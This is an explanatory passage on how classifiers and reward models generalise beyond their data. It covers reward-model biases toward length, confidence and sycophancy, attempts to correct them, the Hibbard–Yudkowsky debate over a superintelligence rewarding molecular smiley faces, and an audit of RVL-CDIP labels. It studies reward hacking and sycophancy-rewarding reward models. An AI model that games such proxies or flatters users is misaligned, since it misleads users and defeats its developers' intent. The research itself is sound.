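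- **Comparisons across prompts.** *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt. Comparing an answer about grapes with one about opening times would put both questions on one scale. Adding the same constant to every score would still leave the loss unchanged, though. Statisticians usually remove this last freedom by making the scores sum to zero, which is a convention and has nothing to do with quality.
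- **Reference responses.** Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace a response's score with the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. A value of 0.9 then has a clear meaning, but if the reference model usually gives dangerous advice about grapes, an answer at 0.9 may be dangerous too.

Only the ratings say anything about quality in absolute terms, and somebody still has to decide which rating is good enough.

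### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, and either can differ from the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) use "prompt shift" for a change in the prompts and "response shift" for a change in the responses to the same kind of prompt. Prompt shift happens if the public starts asking the shelter's assistant about rabbits. Response shift happens if the shelter replaces the language model behind the assistant, because the answers change while the questions stay the same. Training a policy also causes response shift.

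In an early experiment, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. They then translated the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error here is the average difference between the model's confidence in its choices and the share of them that were right.

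| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses cost more than three times as much accuracy as translating the prompts, and it also made the model's confidence less trustworthy.

To vary the size of the shift, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. When they altered a small share of the words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they altered most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. As both responses turn into noise, their scores move closer together and the predicted preference approaches 50%, which resembles the drift that Kang and colleagues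 found in classifiers. Responses that differ only moderately from the training data are therefore more dangerous than those that differ greatly.

Accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers had expected, even when the prompts consisted entirely of random words. The model had apparently learned to judge summaries largely without using the source text. These results come from one small model and one task. LeVine and colleagues caution that random word changes do not represent any real shift, and that the human preferences may no longer apply to badly garbled summaries.

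### Scores implied by a policy

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself on the preference pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry loss. The trained policy π then implies a score for any response,

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it much more probable. An explicit reward model, by contrast, computes its score with a separate final layer.

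Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models in 2024. They trained both kinds on each of three preference collections, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and using three random seeds. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own collection and on five other collections. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the tests on familiar data, which is about even, but in over 90% of the tests on unfamiliar data. For example, with Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preference labels, the implicit version was more accurate on held-out pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other five collections (66.3% against 68.3%). The implicit model also did worse than the explicit one when only the prompts or only the responses differed from the training data.

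Accuracy on another collection also depends on who labelled it. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in two of the six collections and people chose them in the other four, so part of each model's fall in accuracy may come from disagreement between judges. That disagreement would affect both kinds of model, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

A year later, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* narrowed the finding. It compared explicit and implicit models trained on the same collection, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models usually did worse on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. The paper attributes the difference to how the two kinds learn. An explicit model's score depends on the features of the whole response, so raising it for one response tends to raise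 it for others with similar features. An implicit model's score depends on the probability of the particular words, so raising it for one response may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

The same researchers tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. The implicit model judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not produce any correct routes.

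### Length, confidence and other surface cues

Quality and surface cues such as length often go together in preference data, so the data don't settle which one a reward model will rely on. Testing this requires pairs of responses in which the two conflict, and RM-Bench, a widely used benchmark, includes such pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the benchmark as containing each correct and each incorrect response in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with formatting such as headings and lists. In the easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs the incorrect one does. A reward model that responds to content does well on both, while one that relies on length or formatting does well only on the easy pairs.

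Newer tests cover more cues. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the hard pairs from RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench, which has separate sets for length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares rewrites with the same content but different lengths, so a reward model that consistently scores the longer one higher must be biased toward length.

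Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models: four near the top of current rankings, and the older DeBERTa model that LeVine and colleagues had used.

One test of length bias used wrong and right answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 and 171 words respectively. A language model then expanded the right answers to an average of 477 words. The DeBERTa model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones at the original lengths, but it usually scored the expanded right answers above the wrong ones. Several of the newer models did the opposite, scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one more often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected. Knowing that reward models have a length bias is therefore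 not enough to predict its direction in a particular model.

The bias against expressed doubt was more uniform. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, every model preferred the confident version more often than the hedged one. The position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list also affected all five models, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions.

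To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right before they added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the models scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the strong recent models did so in 58%.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. These correlations predict little about the score of a single response, but over a large set the reward model could favour responses that resemble one language model's writing.

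### Which biases survive correction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's final features over responses with a cue, such as hedging, and over matching responses without it. The difference between the averages gave a direction in feature space, and they subtracted each response's component along that direction before computing its score.

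The correction worked well for length and expressions of doubt. After it, the models still scored direct answers above hedged ones when they could identify the right answer, and scored hedged answers higher when they could not. For position, the correction clearly helped three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, was 70.1% before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards.

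The strength of the correction has to be chosen carefully. The researchers also attached the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked how well the highest-scoring label correlated with the reward model's own accuracy. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another whose confidence had initially been more informative.

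Correction did not remove sycophancy. Any correction that reduced agreement with users' wrong answers also reduced agreement with their right ones or caused other losses, apparently because the features for agreement and correctness overlap. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' styles as resistant to this kind of correction.

When a bias disappears from a test, another may have taken its place. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model against one of the same family of reward models and subtracted points for length. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the length penalty. The researchers prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a bias that is gone from one that another bias has replaced, even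 if the testers know the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out a replacement, which has to include responses selected by the corrected reward model or produced by a language model trained against it.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model is built on a language model, its base model, whose tendencies can determine scores in cases the preference data do not settle. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", relatively higher, while those built on Meta's Llama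 favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The difference was medium-sized and reversed, as it should, for questions about the worst thing ever.

The ten models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When the researchers used a different dataset and varied the amount of data, it took about 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, but that did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved the base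 model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

Before any reward training, the base language models showed the same tendencies in the probabilities they gave to these words. A developer can therefore use a reward model's base model to get a first estimate of how the reward model leans on a question of value. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and long responses contain many other cues that may outweigh such a leaning.

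### Reward models that give a verdict in words

The models discussed so far mostly output a number. A generative reward model instead uses a language model's ordinary output to name the better response, sometimes after writing out its reasons. *GRAM* (2025) compares the two approaches. The numerical model was more accurate on 1,000 test examples from the same source as the training data, while the generative model was more accurate on 3,000 examples from RewardBench, an unfamiliar benchmark. The paper treats reasoning before the verdict as a further extension, so this result supports the generative format but does not show that writing out reasons helps.

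A reward model that ranks responses more accurately is not always better for training a policy. *RRC* (2026) reports training both kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative one ranked responses much more accurately but was less useful for policy training, which requires a number for each response. Developers usually use the probability of the word that names the winner as that number, although the model was trained to compare responses rather than grade them.

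Generative models also have weaknesses on unfamiliar data. *RM-OPD* (2026) tested several on chat questions outside their three training domains. A model trained on all three domains at once scored 58.1%, below its base model's 59.4%. The paper's method, which trains a specialist for each domain and then combines them, scored 61.0%, but on one creative writing test it scored 65.0%, below the 67.7% from mixed training. A model that reads two responses together can also change its preference when their order is swapped, which cannot happen with a model that scores each response separately. *ConsistRM* (2026) found that a standard training method improved consistency under swapping by 1.4 points, while its own method, which trains the model on its more consistent judgements, improved it by 5.3.

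A language model can be asked to rate responses on a scale with a stated meaning, but its ratings still tend to be higher for some prompts than for others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate responses from 0 to 4 without written reasoning, and averaged ten ratings for each response. On HelpSteer, the responses the two models selected had average human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, within the range for responses selected by the six numerical reward models. On HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly varied from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts accounted for about half of the variation in the two models' ratings.

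## Whether a pretrained model already draws the right boundary

The shelter's photographs of black cats and white dogs don't settle how to label a white cat, but the data developers use to pretrain large models might. It includes pictures of white cats, cartoon cats and cat-shaped cushions, and what people have written about them. The shelter could therefore skip its own examples and ask a pretrained model to sort arrivals by the words "cat" and "dog". That works if the model applies the two words as the staff would, including to animals that nobody thought to mention.

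In 2006, before such models existed, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar bet. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Yudkowsky was a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their example was a machine that learns to recognise a smile.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed making very capable machines safe by first building relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently fix what these machines learned as the values of more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy. In current terms, the simple machine is a reward model and the intelligent one is a policy. Hibbard preferred this to laws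 for robots, which he thought would fail because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. He also warned that using a single number such as average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, and that Yudkowsky should not assume it would fail at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". He added that in 2004 he had changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement.

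Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the problem was general to supervised learning and that even a network the size of a galaxy would make the same mistake. He argued that while the machine is weak, it cannot produce molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile", and by the time it can produce them, it is too late to correct it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this scenario incoherent because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one.

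In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky pointed out that any system can tell a smiley face from a human smile, because the pixels differ, but may still give both the same label. The rest of the dispute depends on this distinction. *Magical Categories* (2008) sets out his argument more fully. He imagines training data with three smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later the system encounters another smile, some galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. One rule groups the molecular faces with the smiles and another does not, and both fit the training data perfectly. The rule the system learns depends on how it generalises, but no fact about the pictures settles which rule is correct, because that depends on what its builders want. For example, someone sorting artworks might well say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

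Hibbard had already given his best answer to this in an email of 15 June 2006. He accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was a better description of the goal than "recognise accurately". But he argued that people understand one another only because they largely agree on classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to share that consensus. He conceded that some cases are ambiguous and that no machine could match everybody on those. His claim covered only cases where a consensus exists, so it can be tested.

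### The story about the tanks

Yudkowsky illustrated his argument with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it then labelled another 100 photographs without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

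Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source for the tank story and that it might not be true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on whose tanks they were, whether the pictures came from the air or the ground, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or differences in film development. The story probably began at a talk in the early 1960s, where Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that a network might have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his guess. A team working on tank recognition at about that time processed its images in a way that removed overall brightness.

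The skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks is a better example of the same problem.

### What the count of possible rules leaves out

*Magical Categories* also contains a counting argument like the one for the white cat, applied to all the ways of dividing small black-and-white images into smiles and everything else.

Critics accept the arithmetic but reply that it doesn't show which rule a real learner will choose. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit, a classifier choosing among 1,000 labels would get about one new photograph in a thousand right, whereas the ResNet-50 copies described earlier got about three quarters right. Yudkowsky did say that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, so the disagreement is about how well the biases of actual learners match people's intentions. In one example, he mocked the idea of producing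 winning chess moves by training a neural network on won and lost games. That idea has proved partly right. The strongest chess programs now rely on neural networks, but they combine them with search and learn from self-play or from positions that another program has evaluated.

Someone can reject Yudkowsky's argument and still think AI could be dangerous. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes many of Yudkowsky's arguments but still puts the probability of doom at around 5%.

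The critics' strongest evidence is that language models trained on broad collections of text mostly use words such as "smile" and "happy" as people do. One reader of *Magical Categories* asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces and reported that it did not mistake them for what people want. Matthew Barnett argued more generally in a 2023 essay that GPT-4 could already distinguish outcomes people value from those they don't about as well as most people can. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested.

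The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, also gives a theoretical reason to expect such agreement. Temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how a balloon will behave, without the position of every air molecule inside it. The hypothesis holds that the world contains such summaries at many levels, and that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same ones because they help with prediction. If it is correct, a learner doesn't need to resemble a human to end up with the concept "cat". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, anticipated part of this in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He argued that intelligence requires the ability to form reliable deep abstractions. A superintelligent machine might still cover the world in happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

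Pretraining also meets a condition Yudkowsky set in his email of 12 June 2006, where he wrote that builders must put additional information into the system's prior state to get the intended classification. He was thinking of labelled examples as the source of that information. A model pretrained on billions of sentences about faces, drawings, toys and feelings starts with far more of it than three smiles could provide.

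### Having a concept and training on it

Yudkowsky replied to Legg that a given example fits more than one deep abstraction. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good. Even if a learner has all three concepts, a set of labelled apples won't reveal which one the labels refer to.

In the earlier example, the colour and shape weights both started at zero, and the trained classifier labelled the white cat a dog. Suppose the engineers instead take the starting weights from what a pretrained model associates with the word "cat", which gives 0 for colour and 5 for shape. The white cat then has a logit of 5 and gets the label "cat" before any training.

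Training on the shelter's photographs still pushes the weights in the direction (3, 1). After training has added t(3, 1) to the weights, the black cat's logit is 5 + 10t and the white cat's is 5 − 8t. The classifier labels the white cat a dog once t passes 0.625, when the black cat's logit is 11.25 and its probability of being a cat is 99.999%. Reaching that point would take a great many steps, because the steps shrink as the classifier's confidence on its training animals rises, so after a short period of training it still sorts animals by the pretrained concept.

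Many developers instead keep a pretrained model's features, discard its last layer and train a new one from scratch on their own labels. The features may represent both species and colour well, but the new layer starts with no preference for either, and the shelter's labels still fit both. Developers who rely on pretraining to settle unlabelled cases should therefore check whether their method uses the model's concept or only its features.

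The same distinction answers Hibbard's charge of inconsistency. In his 2001 proposal, the recogniser and the superintelligence are separate systems. The superintelligence could understand that molecular smiley faces make nobody happy while the simple recogniser that supplies its rewards still gives them a high score, because a policy's understanding doesn't correct its reward model. In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard withdrew the idea of fixing the recogniser in advance. That removes this weakness, since a recogniser that keeps learning can receive new labels when new cases appear. Yudkowsky did not think that helped, and in *Magical Categories* he predicted that the machine would then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "yes".

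Developers can now ask a language model whether a result would make people happy and use its answer as the reward, an option neither man discussed. The pretrained concept then supplies the signal, and Barnett's argument is strongest here. The argument still depends on the model's answers staying correct for the outputs that a policy produces during training, and a few questions about smiley faces cannot establish that.

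### Boundaries that depend on a decision

Yudkowsky also raised an objection that better learning cannot remove. He considered Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. Suppose a system learns to tell living people from dead people using pictures of ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the moral considerations that life support raises would not have affected the labels. The system cannot recover those considerations from the labels, however intelligent it is.

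The case is not new to a current language model, because its training data include decades of argument about life support. But the people who wrote those arguments disagreed, so a model that has learned the debate accurately has learned that there are several positions. If it answers yes or no, it has picked one. New cases will also keep raising considerations that nobody has yet discussed, which is related to what philosophers of language call open texture.

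Similarly, a pretrained model may have learned that owners, breeders and lawmakers class wolfdogs differently, but it can't infer from that how the shelter will class them.

### Do models arrive at the same concepts?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, separately trained models should come to represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which researchers have tested extensively. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the hypothesis that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process text or images.

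Two methods are commonly used to measure how similarly two models represent the same inputs. The first compares each input's nearest neighbours. For example, researchers give both models the same 1,001 pictures and, for each picture, list the ten others that each model represents most similarly. If the two lists for a picture share six entries, the overlap is 60%, whereas unrelated models would overlap by about 1% by chance. The second method compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Its best-known example is centred kernel alignment (CKA).

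Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in how researchers had used such scores. Wider networks can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Studies also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both flaws by calculating the score that chance alone would produce. After the correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared but the rise in neighbour overlap remained, which means that larger models increasingly agreed on which things are neighbours, though not on how far apart those neighbours are.

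Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this result in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They therefore regard convergence of the overall pattern as an open question, though neither side denies that neighbours converge.

Some of the similarity may also have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found needed correction. Still, the result for random weights shows that similar architecture alone can produce a high score.

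Agreement between models on nearest neighbours would help with some unsettled cases. If the white cat's nearest neighbours in a model are all cats, spreading labels from neighbour to neighbour will label it correctly, and another model with the same neighbours will give the same result. The wolfdog's nearest neighbours are presumably some dogs and some wolves, so two models can agree on all of them without showing where the boundary between dogs and wolves belongs.

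*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a model's feature activates for both human smiles and molecular smiley faces. It might represent "smile", in which case activating for the molecular faces is an error, or it might represent "smile or smiley face", in which case both activations are correct. Finding the same feature in a hundred models would not settle which one it represents. It would be evidence that the models share a concept, but only a comparison with people can show that people have the same concept.

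### Where people agree with one another

The clearest test of Hibbard's claim about consensus comes from word meanings. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) measured how well experts and language models agreed on which dictionary sense a word had in a given sentence. It used kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With the very fine distinctions of WordNet, a large database of word senses, kappa was 0.600 between two experts and 0.551 between an expert and a leading model. When the researchers merged the senses into broader groups on which the experts agreed, the models' agreement with the experts was no longer significantly lower than the experts' agreement with one another.

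That result fits what Hibbard wrote in 2006, with one reservation. The models did slightly better than the experts on the researchers' own set of broad senses and slightly worse on the publicly available sets. None of these differences was significant, so the safe conclusion is that models come close to experts on broad distinctions and fall short on fine ones.

People in general may agree less than experts do. *Shades of Zero* (2025) asked participants to sort described events into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Their answers matched the researchers' labels in 96% of trials for probable events and 83% for inconceivable ones, but only 63% for impossible and 55% for improbable ones. A developer who scored a model against the researchers' labels would mark it wrong in many cases where it gave the same answer as ordinary people.

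A better target is the share of people who choose each label. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) tried to predict those shares from the internal representations of language models, and concluded that the representations reflect human judgements of plausibility. However, the predictions required first fitting a statistical model to people's answers. The language models contained information about how people's answers split, but extracting it took human data, which is another example of the gap between having a concept and using it to assign a label.

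### Atypical and borderline members

Membership in everyday categories comes in degrees. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses as a benchmark a classic set of human data on 449 items in 18 categories. The data record how typical each item is of its category and how certain people are that it belongs there. For example, a dress is a typical piece of clothing, while it is doubtful whether a sticking plaster counts as clothing.

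Models reproduce these gradations only roughly. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which examines categories in Italian, notes that earlier studies found only moderate correlations between human and model judgements of typicality. In its own tests, models had to pick the more typical of two category members. They were less accurate when people named the two about equally readily, which is where a developer would most want help.

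The gap between models and people is wider for judgements about events. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's judgements of whether events were typical or atypical of a situation with those of 28 combinations of language model and prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with written reasoning had a kappa above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and atypical ones (0.51). What usually happens after somebody thanks her boss is less clearly defined than what counts as a bird, so these figures probably understate agreement on ordinary categories.

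Models also agree with one another far more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a member of various categories and compared their answers with the first answers people gave. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, compared with 31% of people's. Tomato made up 11% of people's answers for a vegetable and 0.2% of the models'. Across the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of people's, and it was the same for both groups in only five categories.

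Naming examples is a different task from classifying them, so a model that never names "tomato" when asked for a vegetable may still classify it as one. The census nonetheless casts doubt on the common shortcut of asking several models about a borderline case and going with the majority. If the models share the same narrow idea of the category, their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree.

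A model's answer also depends on how the question is asked. *VAQUUM* (2025) tested models that process images and text on words such as "few" and "many", which have no exact limits. The models agreed with human judgements to some extent, and those trained to follow instructions generally did better, but how closely they agreed depended on the testing method. A good result on borderline cases in one format may therefore not carry over to the format in which a classifier will run.

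### A trampoline in court

Courts have begun to consult pretrained models when the wording at issue does not settle a case. In *Snell*, an American insurance dispute, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. The rationale, given in *Speaking of Language* (2026), is that a model trained on a huge amount of ordinary usage should have an accurate, perhaps superhuman, grasp of what words mean. The shelter would rely on the same reasoning if it let a pretrained model decide about wolfdogs.

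*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested the rationale on 138 questions based on real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and to accessories in or on it, and the question is whether a particular loss falls under "accessory" as ordinary speakers understand the word. The researchers assumed ordinary interpretation varies from person to person, so they measured how well the models' answers followed those of a human sample. They conclude that large-scale pretraining is not enough to prepare language models for this kind of interpretation.

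A better model might pass that test, but the problem that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) identifies would remain. Asking a model what "landscaping" means assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption, but the first is false if ordinary speakers are evenly divided on whether the trampoline counts as landscaping. A perfect model of their usage would reproduce that split, and the judge would still have to decide who pays.

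Before relying on a pretrained model, developers can separate the cases people agree on from those they don't. Suppose five members of the shelter's staff independently label 200 unusual arrivals and agree unanimously on 160. If the model gives the same label on 152 of those, it matches the staff's shared judgment 95% of the time. Measuring its accuracy on all 200 would also require right answers for the other 40. A majority vote would produce them, but a three-to-two vote means the staff disagree, and the shelter's managers have to settle that disagreement before anyone can call the model right or wrong.

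## Writing criteria for a category that has only examples

After the shelter's managers decide a case by a three-to-two vote, they can write the decision down so that the next wolfdog doesn't need another vote. Many categories in machine learning have never had written criteria. Somebody collected labelled examples, other people trained classifiers on them, and the examples are the only record of what a category includes. Anyone who wants written criteria has to infer them from those examples.

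*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) did this for RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages divided evenly among 16 categories such as "letter", "memo", "invoice" and "budget". The pages come from an archive made public through litigation against US tobacco companies. The researchers who published RVL-CDIP in 2015 chose the categories partly because the archive held at least 25,000 pages of each. They warned that the categories were "not perfectly distinct" but published no definitions. Staff at the library that hosted the archive probably assigned the original labels. RVL-CDIP nevertheless became the standard test for software that sorts documents, and the best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%.

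### From pages to criteria

Larson and Leach described the categories before judging whether any page belonged. They sampled 1,000 training pages from each category and noted the kinds of page they found. Most categories contained several. "Resume" included ordinary CVs, biographical sketches from US health research grant applications, third-person biographies of executives, and scanned business cards. "Advertisement" included printed advertisements, scripts for television and radio spots, and orders to place an advertisement. Someone starting from their own idea of a resume might have discarded the business cards as mistakes.

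Some kinds of page appeared in two categories, so a rule for one category also affected the other. Checks, for example, made up 8.8% of the sampled "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so Larson and Leach assigned all checks to "budget". If the sampled shares hold for all 25,000 pages in each category, this choice moves about 950 checks out of "invoice", whereas the opposite choice would have moved about 2,200 out of "budget".

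Counting did not always lead to a rule. Press releases occur in "news article" and, more often, in "presentation", and the final criteria still list them under both. A person labelling a new press release can therefore choose either category.

A handwritten letter fits two categories, and sharper definitions would not change that, because "handwritten" describes how the page was made and "letter" describes what kind of document it is. Most such pages in the collection are labelled "handwritten", so Larson and Leach made it a rule that "handwritten" overrides categories that depend on content. They also kept the collection's other consistent labelling patterns. Where the labels followed no consistent pattern, they recorded that a page fitted more than one category.

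Larson and Leach considered the meaning of the word "advertisement" as well as frequency. The phrase "image not available", from a placeholder for a missing scan, appears in the text of 494 pages, 375 of which have the label "advertisement". A purely statistical procedure would have made placeholders a sub-type of advertisement, but Larson and Leach excluded them because the placeholder has nothing to do with advertising.

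Over roughly two years of further labelling, Larson and Leach revised the first draft of the criteria whenever annotators met a boundary case that the criteria did not resolve.

### Checking every page

Seven undergraduate volunteers compared all 400,000 pages with the criteria. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and marked "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether each page met that category's criteria. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the review is more likely to have missed real errors than to have reported false ones.

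The audit distinguishes three kinds of error. A page is "unknown" if it fits none of the 16 categories, "wrong" if a different category fits, and "mixed" if it fits its own category and at least one other.

| Category | Unknown | Wrong | Mixed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Invoice | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
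| Form | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Handwritten | 9.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All 16 categories | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

Of the relabelled letters, 84% became memos. Under the criteria, a letter typically has a letterhead and often opens with "Dear", while a memo often has "To", "From" and "Subject" headings. Larson and Leach concede that this boundary is often unclear and that another team would draw it differently.

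Each error rate depends on the labelling rules used to measure it. Of the relabelled invoices, 1,846 became budgets, and the decision about where checks belong could account for about half of them. Those pages were not mislabelled in any obvious sense before the new rule.

The team compared annotators' judgements on 1,500 pages from five categories and obtained a kappa of 0.74, conventionally considered substantial agreement. These categories include letters and memos, the hardest pair to tell apart, but not budgets and invoices or forms and questionnaires, which also overlap.

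Reading every page turned up more errors than sampling had. *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of training pages, excluding pages with several valid labels. The full review, counting the same way, found 9.0% in the training pages, a larger difference than sampling error would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more of its borders, though their own growing familiarity with the collection may also have contributed. *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, June 2026) gave a figure of 12%. The October figure rises from 10.5% to 11.5% if unsure pages count as errors, so how those pages were treated may explain part of the difference.

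Software could not replace the human review. One common method, confident learning, trains a model on the existing labels and flags those that its predictions contradict. On the test pages, it estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, while the review found an erroneous or unsure label on 11.8%. Confident learning found at most 23% of the wrong labels. The method works when errors are rare and scattered, but here the same kinds of error recurred throughout the collection, and the model had learned them.

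### What classifiers learned instead

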